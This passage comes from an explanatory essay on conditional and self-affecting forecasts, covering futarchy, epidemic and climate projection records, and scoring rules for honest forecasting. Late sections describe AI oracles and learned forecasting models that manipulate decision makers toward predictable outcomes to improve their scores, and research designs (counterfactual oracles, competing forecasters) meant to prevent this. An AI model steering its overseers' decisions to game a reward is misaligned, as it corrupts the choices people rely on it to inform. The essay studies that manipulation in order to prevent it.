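A forecast can also affect the outcome without affecting whether the named action is taken. Suppose a government is considering a lockdown against an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people if there were no lockdown and everybody carried on as normal. For every 1,000 deaths forecast without a lockdown, the public takes enough extra care to prevent 500. If the forecaster announces 100,000 deaths and the government does nothing, 50,000 people die. The correct forecast is 66,667, but the forecaster can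 find it only by predicting the public's reaction, which the conditional forecast was supposed to make unnecessary. American phone records from 2020 suggest that this is a serious problem for epidemic forecasts, since people greatly reduced their movements before governments ordered them to.

The theorem allows A to include several things at once, so the forecaster could give separate figures for a careful public and a careless one. The figures would be correct again, but the government can choose only whether to order the lockdown, so it would have to estimate the public's caution itself.

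### Options that nobody tries

After the town repairs its dam, nobody can check the 30% figure. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of accuracy. A conditional forecast is observationally correct if it is right about what would follow from every action that still has some chance of happening after publication, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the actions that have no chance.

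In the epidemic example, suppose that no wave would have come even without distancing. A forecaster who wrongly announces a 100% chance of a wave without distancing and 0% with it will still persuade policymakers to impose distancing. No wave comes, just as forecast, and the false 100% figure is never tested because policymakers believed it. Repeating the forecast does not help, because they make the same choice every time. But if the forecaster wrongly says that doing nothing is safe, policymakers do nothing and the wave exposes the mistake. Errors that make an option look worse than it is therefore tend to last longer than errors that make it look better. A dishonest forecaster can also make such errors deliberately to steer the decision.

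Climate scientists recently dropped one such option, their old worst-case scenario, as "implausible", Cockerill (2026) reports in *Scientists Rule Out a Worst-Case Climate Scenario*. Renewable energy has become much cheaper, many governments have adopted climate policies, and emissions have grown more slowly than that scenario assumed. President Trump declared "good riddance" to it, according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026). *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026) sets out new emissions scenarios for the next round of climate simulations. The high ones explore extreme risks, the medium ones start from current policy, and the low ones follow international agreements.

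The temperatures forecast for the dropped scenario may still be correct, because they were conditional on emissions rising that far. Emissions won't rise that far, perhaps partly because of warnings about those temperatures, so nobody will be able to compare the forecast with a real century of such emissions. But scientists can check the forecasts that the same climate models produced for lower emissions. If one theory generates the forecasts for every option, its success with the options people take is evidence for its forecasts about the others, though this evidence is weaker for options further from anything yet observed.

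### Betting on policies

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a system of government based on conditional forecasts, which he calls futarchy. Voters would decide how to measure national welfare, and betting markets would estimate which policies would increase it. Each proposal would have two markets, one forecasting welfare if the government adopts it and the other if it doesn't. After the decision, the organisers would refund all bets in the market for the option not taken. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that the market on a rejected policy has to shut down because its condition can no longer occur.

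In June 2025 the blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objected that such markets estimate the wrong quantity. People with high levels of vitamin D are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer, thinner and healthier. Someone betting on a stranger's survival should take the vitamin level into account even if vitamin D does nothing. Similarly, someone betting on what will happen if a government adopts a policy should take into account anything the adoption reveals, but the government wants to know only what the policy would cause.

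One of Dynomight's examples concerns the risk of nuclear war if an American president imposes a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Suppose that the president is either bold, with a probability of 20%, or cautious. Without a no-fly zone, the risk of war is 12% under a bold president and 2% under a cautious one, and the zone would lower either figure by one point. A bold president is 80% likely to impose it and a cautious one 5% likely. If the president does impose it, the probability of boldness rises to

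(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 80%

and if not, it falls to 5%. Bettors should therefore put the risk of war at

with the zone: 0.8 × 11% + 0.2 × 1% = 9%

without it: 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.5%

Both prices are accurate, but a reader who took the difference between them as the effect of the zone would think the zone adds 6.5 points to the risk, when it removes one. Statisticians call this confounding. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) had described the same flaw ten years earlier, with an example in which a North Korean leader's hold on power affects both an American election and the chance of a nuclear attack.

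Confounding also violates the theorem's condition, because the president's character influences both the action and the outcome. The prices can then become wrong because presidents act on them. If cautious presidents read the prices and stop imposing no-fly zones, only bold presidents will impose them, and the risk of war with a zone rises from 9% to 11%.

An expert can avoid the trap by estimating instead how the risk would change if a president of either kind imposed the zone. Market organisers can't easily pay people for that estimate, since they see only the decisions presidents actually make. Dynomight proves that no payment formula solves this if the organisers refund bets whenever the price ends below a set level. Two bettors may agree about every case in which their bets would count but disagree about the cases in which they would get refunds. They expect the same winnings from any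 bet, so they will bid the same, and the price cannot reflect their disagreement.

### Hanson's replies

Hanson answered in *Decision Conditional Prices Reflect Causal Chances* that traders use everything they know about causes rather than relying on crude correlations, and that they lose money if they reason badly. He says the distortion arises only if the decision maker knows something that traders don't, such as the president's own character. He proposes letting insiders trade and announcing exactly when the decision will come, so that the price reflects all the relevant information by then.

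Letting the market itself decide would stop officials' hidden motives from mattering, but Dynomight argues, using an example with two coins, that the market could still choose the worse option. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People bet that each coin will land heads, and the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but bettors should pay more for coin B. If somebody discovers that B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it, and people who bet on it will win. If somebody discovers that it always lands tails, its price will fall and they will get their money back.

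Bolton Bailey tried this on the betting site Manifold, under rules that revealed the truth about coin B a day before betting closed. According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, the price of coin B quickly rose to about 90%. That was a poor estimate of a 59% chance, but the procedure was good because everyone would know by the close whether to choose B. The final flip would therefore land heads with a probability of 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6, or 84%.

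Dynomight then described a version in which the decision can also go wrong. Every day the organiser has a 1-in-30 chance of closing the market at once and the same chance of revealing the truth about coin B. Bettors break even on coin B at a price U for which

0.5 × (0.59 − U) + 0.5 × 0.59 × (1 − U) = 0

or about 74 cents. That is more than coin A's 60 cents, so whenever the market closes before the truth comes out, the organiser flips the worse coin.

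In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices are badly biased in both versions. He blames the bias on new information that arrives after traders set a price but before anyone decides. If the time of the decision is uncertain, he would hold a new market just before each moment when it might be made, with waiting as a third option. This would work for the coins, but a government would have to ensure that nothing important comes to light between the last trades and the decision, which is easier for a scheduled vote than in a crisis.

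A later critique, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that the bias can arise even when the market makes the decision and no outside news arrives. Suppose someone proposes a bronze bull in Times Square that would cost half a billion dollars and do slightly more harm than good. If traders believe the market would approve such a luxury only when the economy is strong, approval becomes a sign of good times. They then bet that welfare will be high if the bull is built, and those bets get it approved. A proposal for an economic rescue could fail because its approval would suggest that a crisis was coming.

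The argument depends on how much traders reveal before the decision. If the price reflected everything they knew about the economy, they would learn nothing new from approval and the bull would lose. But traders often keep some of their knowledge private, and markets are most useful when knowledge is scattered among many people. The critique cites Ford's internal markets on possible car features as evidence. Traders there were much too optimistic about features with low prices, perhaps because they assumed that Ford would test only promising ones. This evidence is weak, however, because the organisers may also have cancelled some of those bets instead of settling them.

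Choosing at random would remove the confounding, as it does in medical trials. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals the market favours, to improve estimates of what happens without them. In the example with expected losses of 300 and 90, this would raise the expected loss by 0.05 × 210, or 10.5, per decision. According to the critique, however, randomising 5% of decisions leaves 95% of the correlation between approval and the state of the economy. Organisers could settle bets only when the choice was random and refund the rest, but this would make manipulation cheap. If 1% of decisions are random and officials otherwise usually follow the price, a bad contractor could profitably risk up to about 160 times the value of a contract to keep its own price high, because it would nearly always get the money back.

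Hanson's argument is stronger in the two-coin case, where the timing can be fixed. For catastrophic risks, Dynomight's more modest advice to read conditional prices as sceptically as any other correlation seems right. Governments act on such risks when they are frightened, so their actions reveal much about what they know.

### Forecasts for an epidemic

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub made conditional forecasts on a large scale. In each round, four to nine research teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for three months to a year ahead under four scenarios. The scenarios usually combined each of two assumptions about one uncertainty with each of two assumptions about another. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assessed the 14 rounds published between February 2021 and November 2022.

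Howerton and colleagues first checked whether the scenarios resembled what happened. Where they had the data, the true value usually fell between the two assumptions. But in half of the rounds, a new variant that nobody had allowed for took over, on average 22 weeks into the projection. They discarded everything after that point and then kept only the scenarios closest to reality, which left 31% of the material. The 31% isn't a success rate, since four different scenarios can't all come true.

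Within that 31%, the teams' combined projections were useful but overconfident. Their 95% ranges contained the true figure about 79% of the time, compared with about 40% for a typical single team. The errors were 39% to 58% smaller than those of a simple model in which the epidemic stayed at its current level. But the teams foresaw only 24% of the periods in which numbers rose. They badly misjudged the Delta wave of 2021, even though their assumptions about how easily Delta spread were right. One likely reason is that people had relaxed during a quiet early summer, and no scenario had specified their behaviour.

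If the models were sound, the scenarios closest to reality should have given the most accurate projections. They did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons, so some projections were right by accident. Howerton and colleagues lacked the data to check the assumptions about distancing and similar measures. They also did not test the difference between scenarios with and without a policy, which is what a government most needs to know. The hub's projections helped persuade American officials to recommend booster vaccines for a wide range of ages in 2022, but nobody can observe the same autumn without the boosters.

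Other epidemic projections have a similar record. *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024* (Bi, Bandekar and colleagues, 2025) reports that its scenarios captured the combined winter peak of the three diseases but missed the separate waves of COVID-19. In Norway, researchers projected hospital admissions of young children with respiratory infections after the pandemic. *The accuracy of forecasted hospital admission for respiratory tract infections in children* found that a scenario based on a return to normal put the monthly peak at 915 admissions, about half the actual 1,810. A more pessimistic scenario put the peak at 1,763, but two months too late.

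### Forecasts for the climate

Climate models have done better, and their errors are easier to separate. A projection of global temperature combines a guess about future emissions with a theory of how the climate responds to them. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections, the earliest from 1970, with the warming that followed. Ten matched the observed temperatures within the margin of error.

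They then corrected for mistaken guesses about emissions. For each projection, they divided the warming by the change in forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap, and compared this ratio with the observed one. Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from 1.5 units of forcing, and the world then warmed by 0.6°C after 1.0 unit. The temperature forecast was 50% too high, but both ratios were 0.6, so the error came from the forcing assumed, not from how the model calculated the climate's response. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations.

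In 1988, James Hansen and colleagues published three warming scenarios and described the middle one as perhaps the most plausible. Both it and the high scenario projected too much warming, but the error disappears when the projections are corrected for the actual forcing. The same correction shows that several models from the early 1970s got the temperature right because two mistakes cancelled out. They left out the time that the oceans take to warm, which made the modelled climate too sensitive, and they left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide.

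The theorem helps explain why these forecasts did so much better than the hub's. A published temperature projection can affect the temperature almost only through emissions and other measurable influences on the atmosphere, and the atmosphere responds the same way whatever people's reasons for emitting. An epidemic forecast can also affect the epidemic through the caution of millions of people, which no scenario describes. Forecasts of war or dangerous technology are more like epidemic forecasts in this respect, and they have no long series of past projections to check.

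Climate projections have a good record of predicting how the climate responds to emissions, but that record doesn't cover the choice of scenarios, which scientists continue to revise. *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C* (Pielke, 2026) compared scenarios with recent emissions and near-term energy forecasts. Those that still fitted had a median warming of 2.1°C by 2100, compared with the 2.2°C found in 2022. There is a separate dispute over whether such scenarios should carry probabilities.

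### Short horizons and sealed forecasts

A forecaster can also avoid the problem by looking only a short way ahead. Boeken and colleagues cite a group of COVID-19 forecasters who limited their forecasts to periods too brief for new public health measures to have much effect. Many people who will enter hospital next week are already infected, so an announcement today cannot prevent their admission. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, guidance written for American health departments in 2025, likewise separates forecasts from scenarios. Short forecasts are also more accurate. The hub's errors were 41% to 104% larger than those of four-week-ahead forecasts, which could use newer data.

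A short-range forecast is safe from people's reactions when they have no time to change the outcome, but then it cannot help them prevent what it predicts. A hospital can still use it to decide how many beds to prepare. Sometimes people can change the outcome even within days, as when a rumour empties a bank in two days. For a danger that takes years to avert, a reliable forecast for the next month comes too late.

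Another approach is to predict what would happen if nobody read the prediction. In the simplest version, a forecaster seals the prediction in an envelope and opens it afterwards, which tests the forecaster's skill but warns nobody. In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke designed a version that people can use, which they call a counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. On a small, randomly chosen fraction of occasions, a machine hides the answer from everyone and later scores it against what happened. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle receives no score. The oracle can therefore score well only by predicting what happens when its answer stays hidden, and it gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

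In the earlier example, a warning made the government much more likely to act and so cut the overall risk from 27.5% to 7.5%. The oracle should answer 27.5%, which is the risk if nobody reads the answer, and that answer remains correct even if its readers then reduce the risk. They learn more from it than from a forecast of 7.5%, but less than from the two conditional figures, because they can't tell from it how much their action would help. The answer also depends on what other people are already doing. If another expert's warning had already made the government 90% likely to act, the oracle would answer 7.5% and could mislead a reader into thinking no further effort was needed.

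This scoring also requires people to go without the answer sometimes. If the machine hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle needs thousands of questions to build a useful record. That is possible for share prices or the weather. For a catastrophe, people would have to judge the oracle by its record on ordinary questions, then rely on the same methods for a question that nobody can score.

### Choosing without a single forecast

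Governments can also look for an action that does tolerably well under every scenario, without deciding how likely each scenario is. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed this approach, known as robust decision making, at the RAND Corporation and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts simulate each policy under thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails badly, and revise it to cope with them.

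In a small invented case, a government can do nothing, take partial measures or take full ones. The table gives the expected loss from each, including its cost:

| Policy | If the danger is slight | If it is moderate | If it is severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 100 | 300 |
| Partial measures | 23 | 45 | 115 |
| Full measures | 45 | 60 | 90 |

One way to compare the policies is by regret, the extra loss from a policy compared with the best one for that scenario. Doing nothing has a regret of 210 if the danger is severe, and full measures have a regret of 35 if it is slight. Partial measures never have a regret of more than 25, so they are the most robust choice. An expert who puts the chance of severe danger at 5% and one who puts it at 35% can both accept that partial measures are better than full ones, because full measures have a lower expected loss only if that chance is above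 37.5%. The threshold is higher still if most of the remaining probability is on slight danger.

This protects the decision from a forecast that shifts as people react to it, because nobody has to predict which scenario will happen. It still relies on conditional forecasts, since every number in the table is one. The figure of 115 could be badly wrong if partial measures were loosely described or nobody had ever tried them.

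The result also depends on which scenarios the analysts include. Suppose they add an extreme danger that would cost 500 with partial measures and 200 with full ones. The regret from partial measures rises to 300, and full measures become the robust choice, however unlikely the extreme case is. Removing a worst case, as climate scientists have just done, can also change which policy looks robust, so analysts still have to judge which dangers are too improbable to include.

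## How can forecasters be rewarded for honesty when their forecasts change events?

A conditional forecast can be correct whatever people do about it, but forecasters may earn more by reporting a different one. Governments, companies and forecasting tournaments often pay forecasters using a formula that compares each forecast with what happened. The formula is a proper scoring rule if forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs, provided that the report does not affect the outcome. Boeken and colleagues note that the computer scientist John McCarthy stated this condition in 1956. Warnings of catastrophe don't meet it, because they are meant to change the outcome.

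### Paying for accuracy

The most common formula is the Brier score, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines as the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a forecast of 30% costs 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q and the forecaster announces p, the average penalty is

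q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's error, which is zero only for an honest report. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.05 for an event with a 5% probability. Forecasters who can't influence the event can't change this second term, so they can reduce the penalty only by being accurate.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 30% scores −1.20 if the event happens and −0.36 if it doesn't. The average score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is also highest when p = q. This formula penalizes confident mistakes more severely, because a forecast of 0% scores negative infinity if the event happens.

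### Why exaggeration pays

Suppose again that a government is as likely to act as the forecast is high, so that the risk is f(p) = 0.30 − 0.25p and the self-consistent forecast is 24%. Putting f(p) in place of q gives an average Brier penalty of

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)) = 1.5p² − 0.85p + 0.30

which is lowest when p = 0.85 ÷ 3, or 28.3%. That report lowers the risk to 22.9%, so the best-paid forecaster overstates the danger by more than five percentage points. The error costs the forecaster about 0.003, but the exaggeration makes the government more likely to act, which makes the outcome more predictable and saves about 0.006. The logarithmic score gives nearly the same result, with a best-paid report of 27.8%.

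The exaggeration makes the world slightly safer in this case, but only because the risk is below 50%. Suppose the risk is 90% without action and 65% with it, so that f(p) = 0.90 − 0.25p. The self-consistent forecast is then 72%, but a forecaster paid by the Brier score earns the most by reporting 68.3%. The lower forecast makes the government less likely to act, which raises the risk to 72.9%. This happens because the forecaster earns more when the outcome is more certain, and a disaster that is already probable becomes more certain as its risk rises.

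The effect can be much larger when forecasts fulfil themselves. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. But a forecaster gets the best average Brier score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run 94.6% likely and gives an average penalty of 0.054. The correct forecast of 10%, which would probably save the bank, gives an average penalty of 0.09. Under the logarithmic score, the forecast with the best average score is about 97%.

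### How large the errors are

These examples are typical. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, the best-paid report is almost never self-consistent, unless it lies at 0% or 100%. No choice of smooth proper scoring rule avoids this. For the Brier score with two outcomes, simple calculus shows why. A best-paid report between 0% and 100% must satisfy

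p − f(p) = (slope of f) × (p − 50%)

The error is therefore zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or is exactly 50%. In the 28.3% example, the slope is −0.25 and the report is 21.7 points below 50%, so the error is 5.4 points.

Oesterheld and colleagues also derive a limit on the error for other formulas. In words, it is

error ≤ influence × (reward for predictability ÷ cost of inaccuracy)

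where influence is the steepness of the response function. The reward for predictability is how fast an honest forecaster's average score rises as the event becomes more certain, and the cost of inaccuracy is how sharply the score falls when the forecaster misreports. Under the Brier score with two outcomes, the error can't exceed half the influence, or 12.5 points when the slope is 0.25.

This suggests designing a formula that penalizes inaccuracy heavily compared with its reward for predictability. With two outcomes, such a formula can make the error as small as the payer likes, but the penalties then vary enormously. Oesterheld and colleagues use a formula in which the penalty for a small misstatement grows exponentially with the probability. To keep the error within one percentage point when the slope is 0.25, the penalty must be about 65 times as large near 67% as near 50%, and about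 270,000 times as large near 75% as near 25%. They prove that every formula with such a guarantee has penalties that grow exponentially. A forecaster would have little reason to take care over probabilities where the penalty is tiny.

Even this repair fails when there are three or more possible outcomes. For any formula, some response functions lead to an error at least roughly proportional to the forecaster's influence. Forecasts of catastrophe often involve three or more outcomes. For example, a war may not happen, may stay limited or may become nuclear.

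To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random response functions with five outcomes each and, for each function, found the report that the Brier score rewarded most. In the 948 cases where the calculation finished, the average distance between the report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. A forecast that is seven percentage points too high for one outcome and seven too low for another has an error of about that size. The report's average distance from the self-consistent forecast was 0.15. Because the response functions were simple and invented, these results show that large errors are possible, but not how common they are among real forecasters.

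This problem is smaller in a market with many small traders. Each trader moves the price only slightly and so gains almost nothing by steering events. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the price in such a market ends up close to a self-consistent forecast. But a market on a rare catastrophe may have few traders, and a trader rich enough to move the price again has an incentive to steer events.

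A forecaster who always gave a self-consistent forecast could still choose between 10% and 90% for the bank. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) argues that this choice is the real danger when the forecaster is an AI system, because the system could learn to use it for its own ends. The paper proposes that the system report a range fixed by a mathematical rule, which leaves it nothing to choose. For simple questions, under a mild assumption, the range lies between the event's probability if the system gives no answer and the self-consistent forecast that repeated correction would reach from there. If a bank run had a 30% chance without any forecast, the system would report 10% to 30%.

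That answer omits the possible panic at 90%. Heitzig also describes a version that includes every self-consistent forecast, but for this bank the range would span at least 10% to 90%, and depositors would learn very little from it. Rewarding ranges is also difficult, because proper scoring rules are hard to design for them. Heitzig's method specifies which answer an obedient system should give, but not how to reward a system for giving it.

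### When the forecast decides the action

Conditional forecasts give the forecaster another way to steer events. In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published an example that can be put in medical terms. Surgery has a 50% chance of curing a patient, and a drug has a 25% chance. The hospital will use whichever treatment has the higher forecast chance of a cure, and it pays the forecaster by the logarithmic score for that treatment only.

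If the forecaster is honest, the hospital operates, and the average score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the forecaster instead claims that surgery has only a 20% chance of success, the hospital prescribes the drug. The forecast for the drug is correct, and the average score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56

The forecaster earns a larger reward by lying because it is easier to predict that the drug will fail than to predict how the surgery will turn out. Nobody discovers the lie, since the patient never has the surgery.

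A forecaster could mislead a government in the same way. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of 95% if the government does nothing and 60% if it acts. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster receives an average penalty of 0.24, because the government acts and makes the outcome less certain. A forecaster who persuades the government that action is useless receives an average penalty of only 0.05. Hudson (2024) observes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one," an extreme example of the incentive to make outcomes easier to predict.

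Betting markets that refund bets on rejected options have a related fault. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. Market prices put the chance of a profit at 67% for solar and 40% for wind. The last expert to trade knows that solar's true chance is only 33%. If the expert corrects the solar price, the company chooses wind, the market refunds the bets on solar, and the expert earns nothing for the correction. The expert does better by correcting the solar price and also claiming that wind has no chance. The company then invests in solar, which is a poor choice, and the expert is rewarded for correcting its price.

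Othman and Sandholm proved that the problem is general. If a decision maker with one forecaster always takes the action that looks best, no formula that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both an honest forecast for that action and the right choice. Each remedy therefore gives up part of this arrangement. The table shows how much the forecaster in the hospital example gains by lying about surgery under each of them:

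| How the hospital pays | Average gain from the lie | What the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score alone | 0.13 | The patient's result |
| Logarithmic score, with a 10% chance of using the worse-looking treatment | −0.22 | Willingness to give some patients the worse treatment |
| A share in the value of a cure, counted as 1 | −0.25 | A measure of how good each result is |
| Logarithmic score minus an honest rival's score | −0.22 | A second forecaster with the same knowledge |
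| A charge for error, leaving out unpredictability | 0 | Several results for each treatment it uses |

### Random choice

Chen and colleagues show how a decision maker can reward honesty in every part of a conditional forecast. The decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen, then divides the forecaster's score by the chance of the action taken. If the hospital uses the worse-looking treatment 10% of the time, it multiplies the forecaster's score by ten when it does. On average, the forecaster earns the same as if the hospital could test both treatments every time, and so does best by forecasting honestly for both.

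Chen and colleagues compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and those less likely to be marked carry more weight. The decision maker can look at the forecasts before setting each action's chance of being chosen, as long as forecasters know that every action will have some chance.

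The chance of deliberately doing nothing can be as small as the decision maker likes, but it can't be zero. If a catastrophe has a 30% risk without action and a 5% risk with it, a 1% chance of doing nothing raises the overall risk by a quarter of a percentage point. That increase may be small, but few governments would do nothing when the random draw required it. If forecasters expect the government to act anyway, they have no reason to be honest about what would happen without action. Hudson adds that decision makers may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices, which the formula requires, and that learning from very small chances takes an enormous amount of data.

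### A share in the result

A decision maker can also give the forecaster a reason to want the same outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* considers an expert who recommends an action and receives shares in its result. Suppose a hospital offers 100 tickets that each pay $1 if the patient recovers, and prices them at 1 cent, 2 cents and so on up to $1. If the expert thinks the patient has a 50% chance of recovering with surgery and a 25% chance with the drug, recommending surgery and buying the 50 cheapest tickets gives an expected profit of $12.25. After recommending the drug, the expert would buy only 25 tickets, for an expected profit of $3. The expert therefore recommends the treatment they think is better, and the number of tickets they buy shows how likely they think it is to succeed.

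The hospital must not let experts sell tickets they don't own, because someone who profits from failure has a reason to recommend the worse treatment. Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that this method can reward an expert for reporting the recommended action's average value, but not for any further detail about its possible results. A project that is certain to save 100 lives has the same average as one with an even chance of saving 200 or none, so the expert has no financial reason to report which one it is.

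Boeken and colleagues avoid this limit in some cases by adding a small bonus for accuracy. If the hospital knows that the better treatment is at least 20 points more likely to succeed than the other, it can pay the expert in proportion to the result and add a bonus worth at most 20 points. The bonus is too small for the expert to gain by recommending a worse but more predictable treatment. A decision maker who doesn't know the gap can pay one expert for the result of a recommendation and another for predicting that result accurately.

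Experts must receive a large share of the profit if they have to do expensive research. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* what a company should offer if it has no idea what the research costs or might reveal. The contract with the best worst-case guarantee gives a single expert half of the profit. The expert may also have to bear half of a loss.

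For public dangers, the harder requirement is measuring the value of the result. A company can pay an expert a share of its profit, but a government would have to put a number on lives, money and freedom before it could pay for the overall result. If it paid only for lives saved, the expert would recommend every precaution, however expensive.

### Competition between forecasters

In Hudson's solution, at least two forecasters predict the result of every action, and each receives their own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero. If one forecaster steers the hospital towards a predictable treatment, the rival's score rises too, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering. This method needs neither random choices nor a measure of value.

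Suppose the hospital believes the more favourable forecast for each treatment. Both forecasters falsely give surgery a 20% chance, and the hospital is about to prescribe the drug. Each forecaster expects a payment of zero. If one switches to the true figure of 50%, the hospital will operate, and the honest forecaster will beat the rival by 0.22 on average. Exaggerating the drug's benefits doesn't work, because the hospital would use the drug and an honest rival would win. Hudson proves that the hospital takes the best action whenever neither forecaster could gain by changing their report. Hudson also proves that a formula that treats all forecasters the same and all outcomes the same can achieve this only if its payments add up to a constant.

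Competition also helps with single forecasts. Suppose the government in the 24% example acts on the average of two forecasts and pays each forecaster the other's Brier penalty minus their own. If one announces 24%, the other expects to lose 1.25(p − 0.24)² by announcing p, and so has no reason to exaggerate. In the bank example, a forecaster who announces 10% beats one who announces 90%, because the average of 50% makes a run 47.6% likely, which is closer to 10% than to 90%. But this result depends on where the tipping point between calm and panic happens to be. If it were at 40% instead of 60%, the forecast of 90% would win.

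Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models learned to predict the outcomes, and a simulated decision maker usually chose actions with favourable forecasts. Models that trained alone became very accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate about all eight actions as a whole, because they learned to steer the decision maker towards predictable ones, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. When models trained against a copy of themselves, they became more accurate about every action, and the decision maker's results kept improving. Competition also removed most of the manipulation from models that had already learned it.

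The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. The copies in the simulation nearly met this assumption because they learned from the same data, but human experts on a catastrophe have different evidence and disagree. A decision maker who believed the more favourable forecast for each action would then be believing whichever expert was most reassuring about it. In theory, a decision maker with two forecasters can average their forecasts instead. The payment must also depend on how much better the winner's forecast was. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites a finding that a single prize for the winner leads forecasters to make more extreme predictions.

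### Charging only for error

The Brier penalty is the sum of the forecast's error and the event's unpredictability, and only the unpredictability gives forecasters a reason to steer events. Boeken and colleagues therefore propose penalizing forecasters for the error alone. Whoever pays the forecasters can't observe the true probability, but can estimate the error from repeated outcomes.

Scoring a forecast against two outcomes is enough to reward honesty. If a forecaster gives each of two similar dams, which fail independently, a 24% chance of failing, the formula of Boeken and colleagues imposes a penalty of 0.058 if neither fails and 0.578 if both do, but gives a reward of 0.182 if exactly one fails. These amounts average zero if the true probability is 24%. Otherwise, the average penalty is the square of the forecast's error. A forecaster who influences the risk can therefore do no better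 than announce a self-consistent forecast, meaning one that matches the risk after the announcement has affected it.

The two outcomes must be independent, which they would not be if one storm threatened both dams. They must also follow from the same forecast under the same conditions, so the method suits loans, patients and traffic better than wars. The formula removes the reward for lying, but it doesn't reward honesty about treatments that nobody uses. In the hospital example, the forecaster who lies about surgery is still right about the drug and receives no penalty, the same result as an honest forecaster.

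### Forecasters who care about the decision

All these payments assume that forecasters care only about their scores, but many people who warn of a catastrophe also want the authorities to act. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study people who gain both from an accurate report and from the decision it triggers. They find that the best rule for making the decision always gives some of these people a reason to misreport, though the decision can still be right.

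Suppose a geologist reports the chance that a volcano will erupt, and the town wants to evacuate if the geologist believes the chance is at least 10%. The geologist is penalized by the Brier score but also wants an evacuation, enough to accept an extra penalty of up to 0.04 for it. Reporting r when the true belief is q adds (r − q)² to the expected penalty. The town should therefore evacuate only if the report is 30% or higher, because (0.30 − 0.10)² = 0.04. A geologist who believes 15% will report 30%, while one who believes 8% will report 8%, because exaggerating to 30% would add more than 0.04. The town then evacuates exactly when it wants to, but many of the reports overstate what the geologist believes.

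This works because the evacuation doesn't affect the eruption, so the town can check the report whether or not it evacuates. The town also has to know how much the geologist wants an evacuation. If it underestimates this, it will evacuate too often.

Voters face a similar problem when they judge a government against an opposition whose advice it did not follow. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) examines whether the public can identify the better informed side by giving points for each decision and its result. If the two sides choose at the same time, a suitable points system will eventually identify the better informed one. In general, no such system works if one side responds to the other's choice, as an opposition usually does.

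Even under the system that works, a government trying to score well may not choose what is best for the public. With two options, no points system can both identify the better informed side and guarantee more than half of the best achievable welfare, and tossing a coin would already secure half.

### When nobody will be left to pay

No one can pay a forecaster after extinction. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability p of extinction by 2100, and will receive a fee minus a Brier penalty that year if anyone is alive to pay it. Payment happens only if humanity survives, in which case the penalty is p². The large penalty for having given extinction a low probability is never collected. The forecaster therefore earns the most by reporting 0%, whatever they believe. The same is true under the logarithmic score, and adding a competitor doesn't help, since both forecasters would report 0%.

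A milder version of the problem affects disasters that people survive. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that a proper scoring rule stops being proper if the date of payment depends on the outcome and forecasters prefer to have money sooner. A catastrophe settles the question on the day it happens, but a forecaster who expected safety has to wait until the deadline. If money at the deadline is worth half as much to the forecaster as money on the day of a disaster, someone who believes the risk is 10% does best by reporting

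0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 18%

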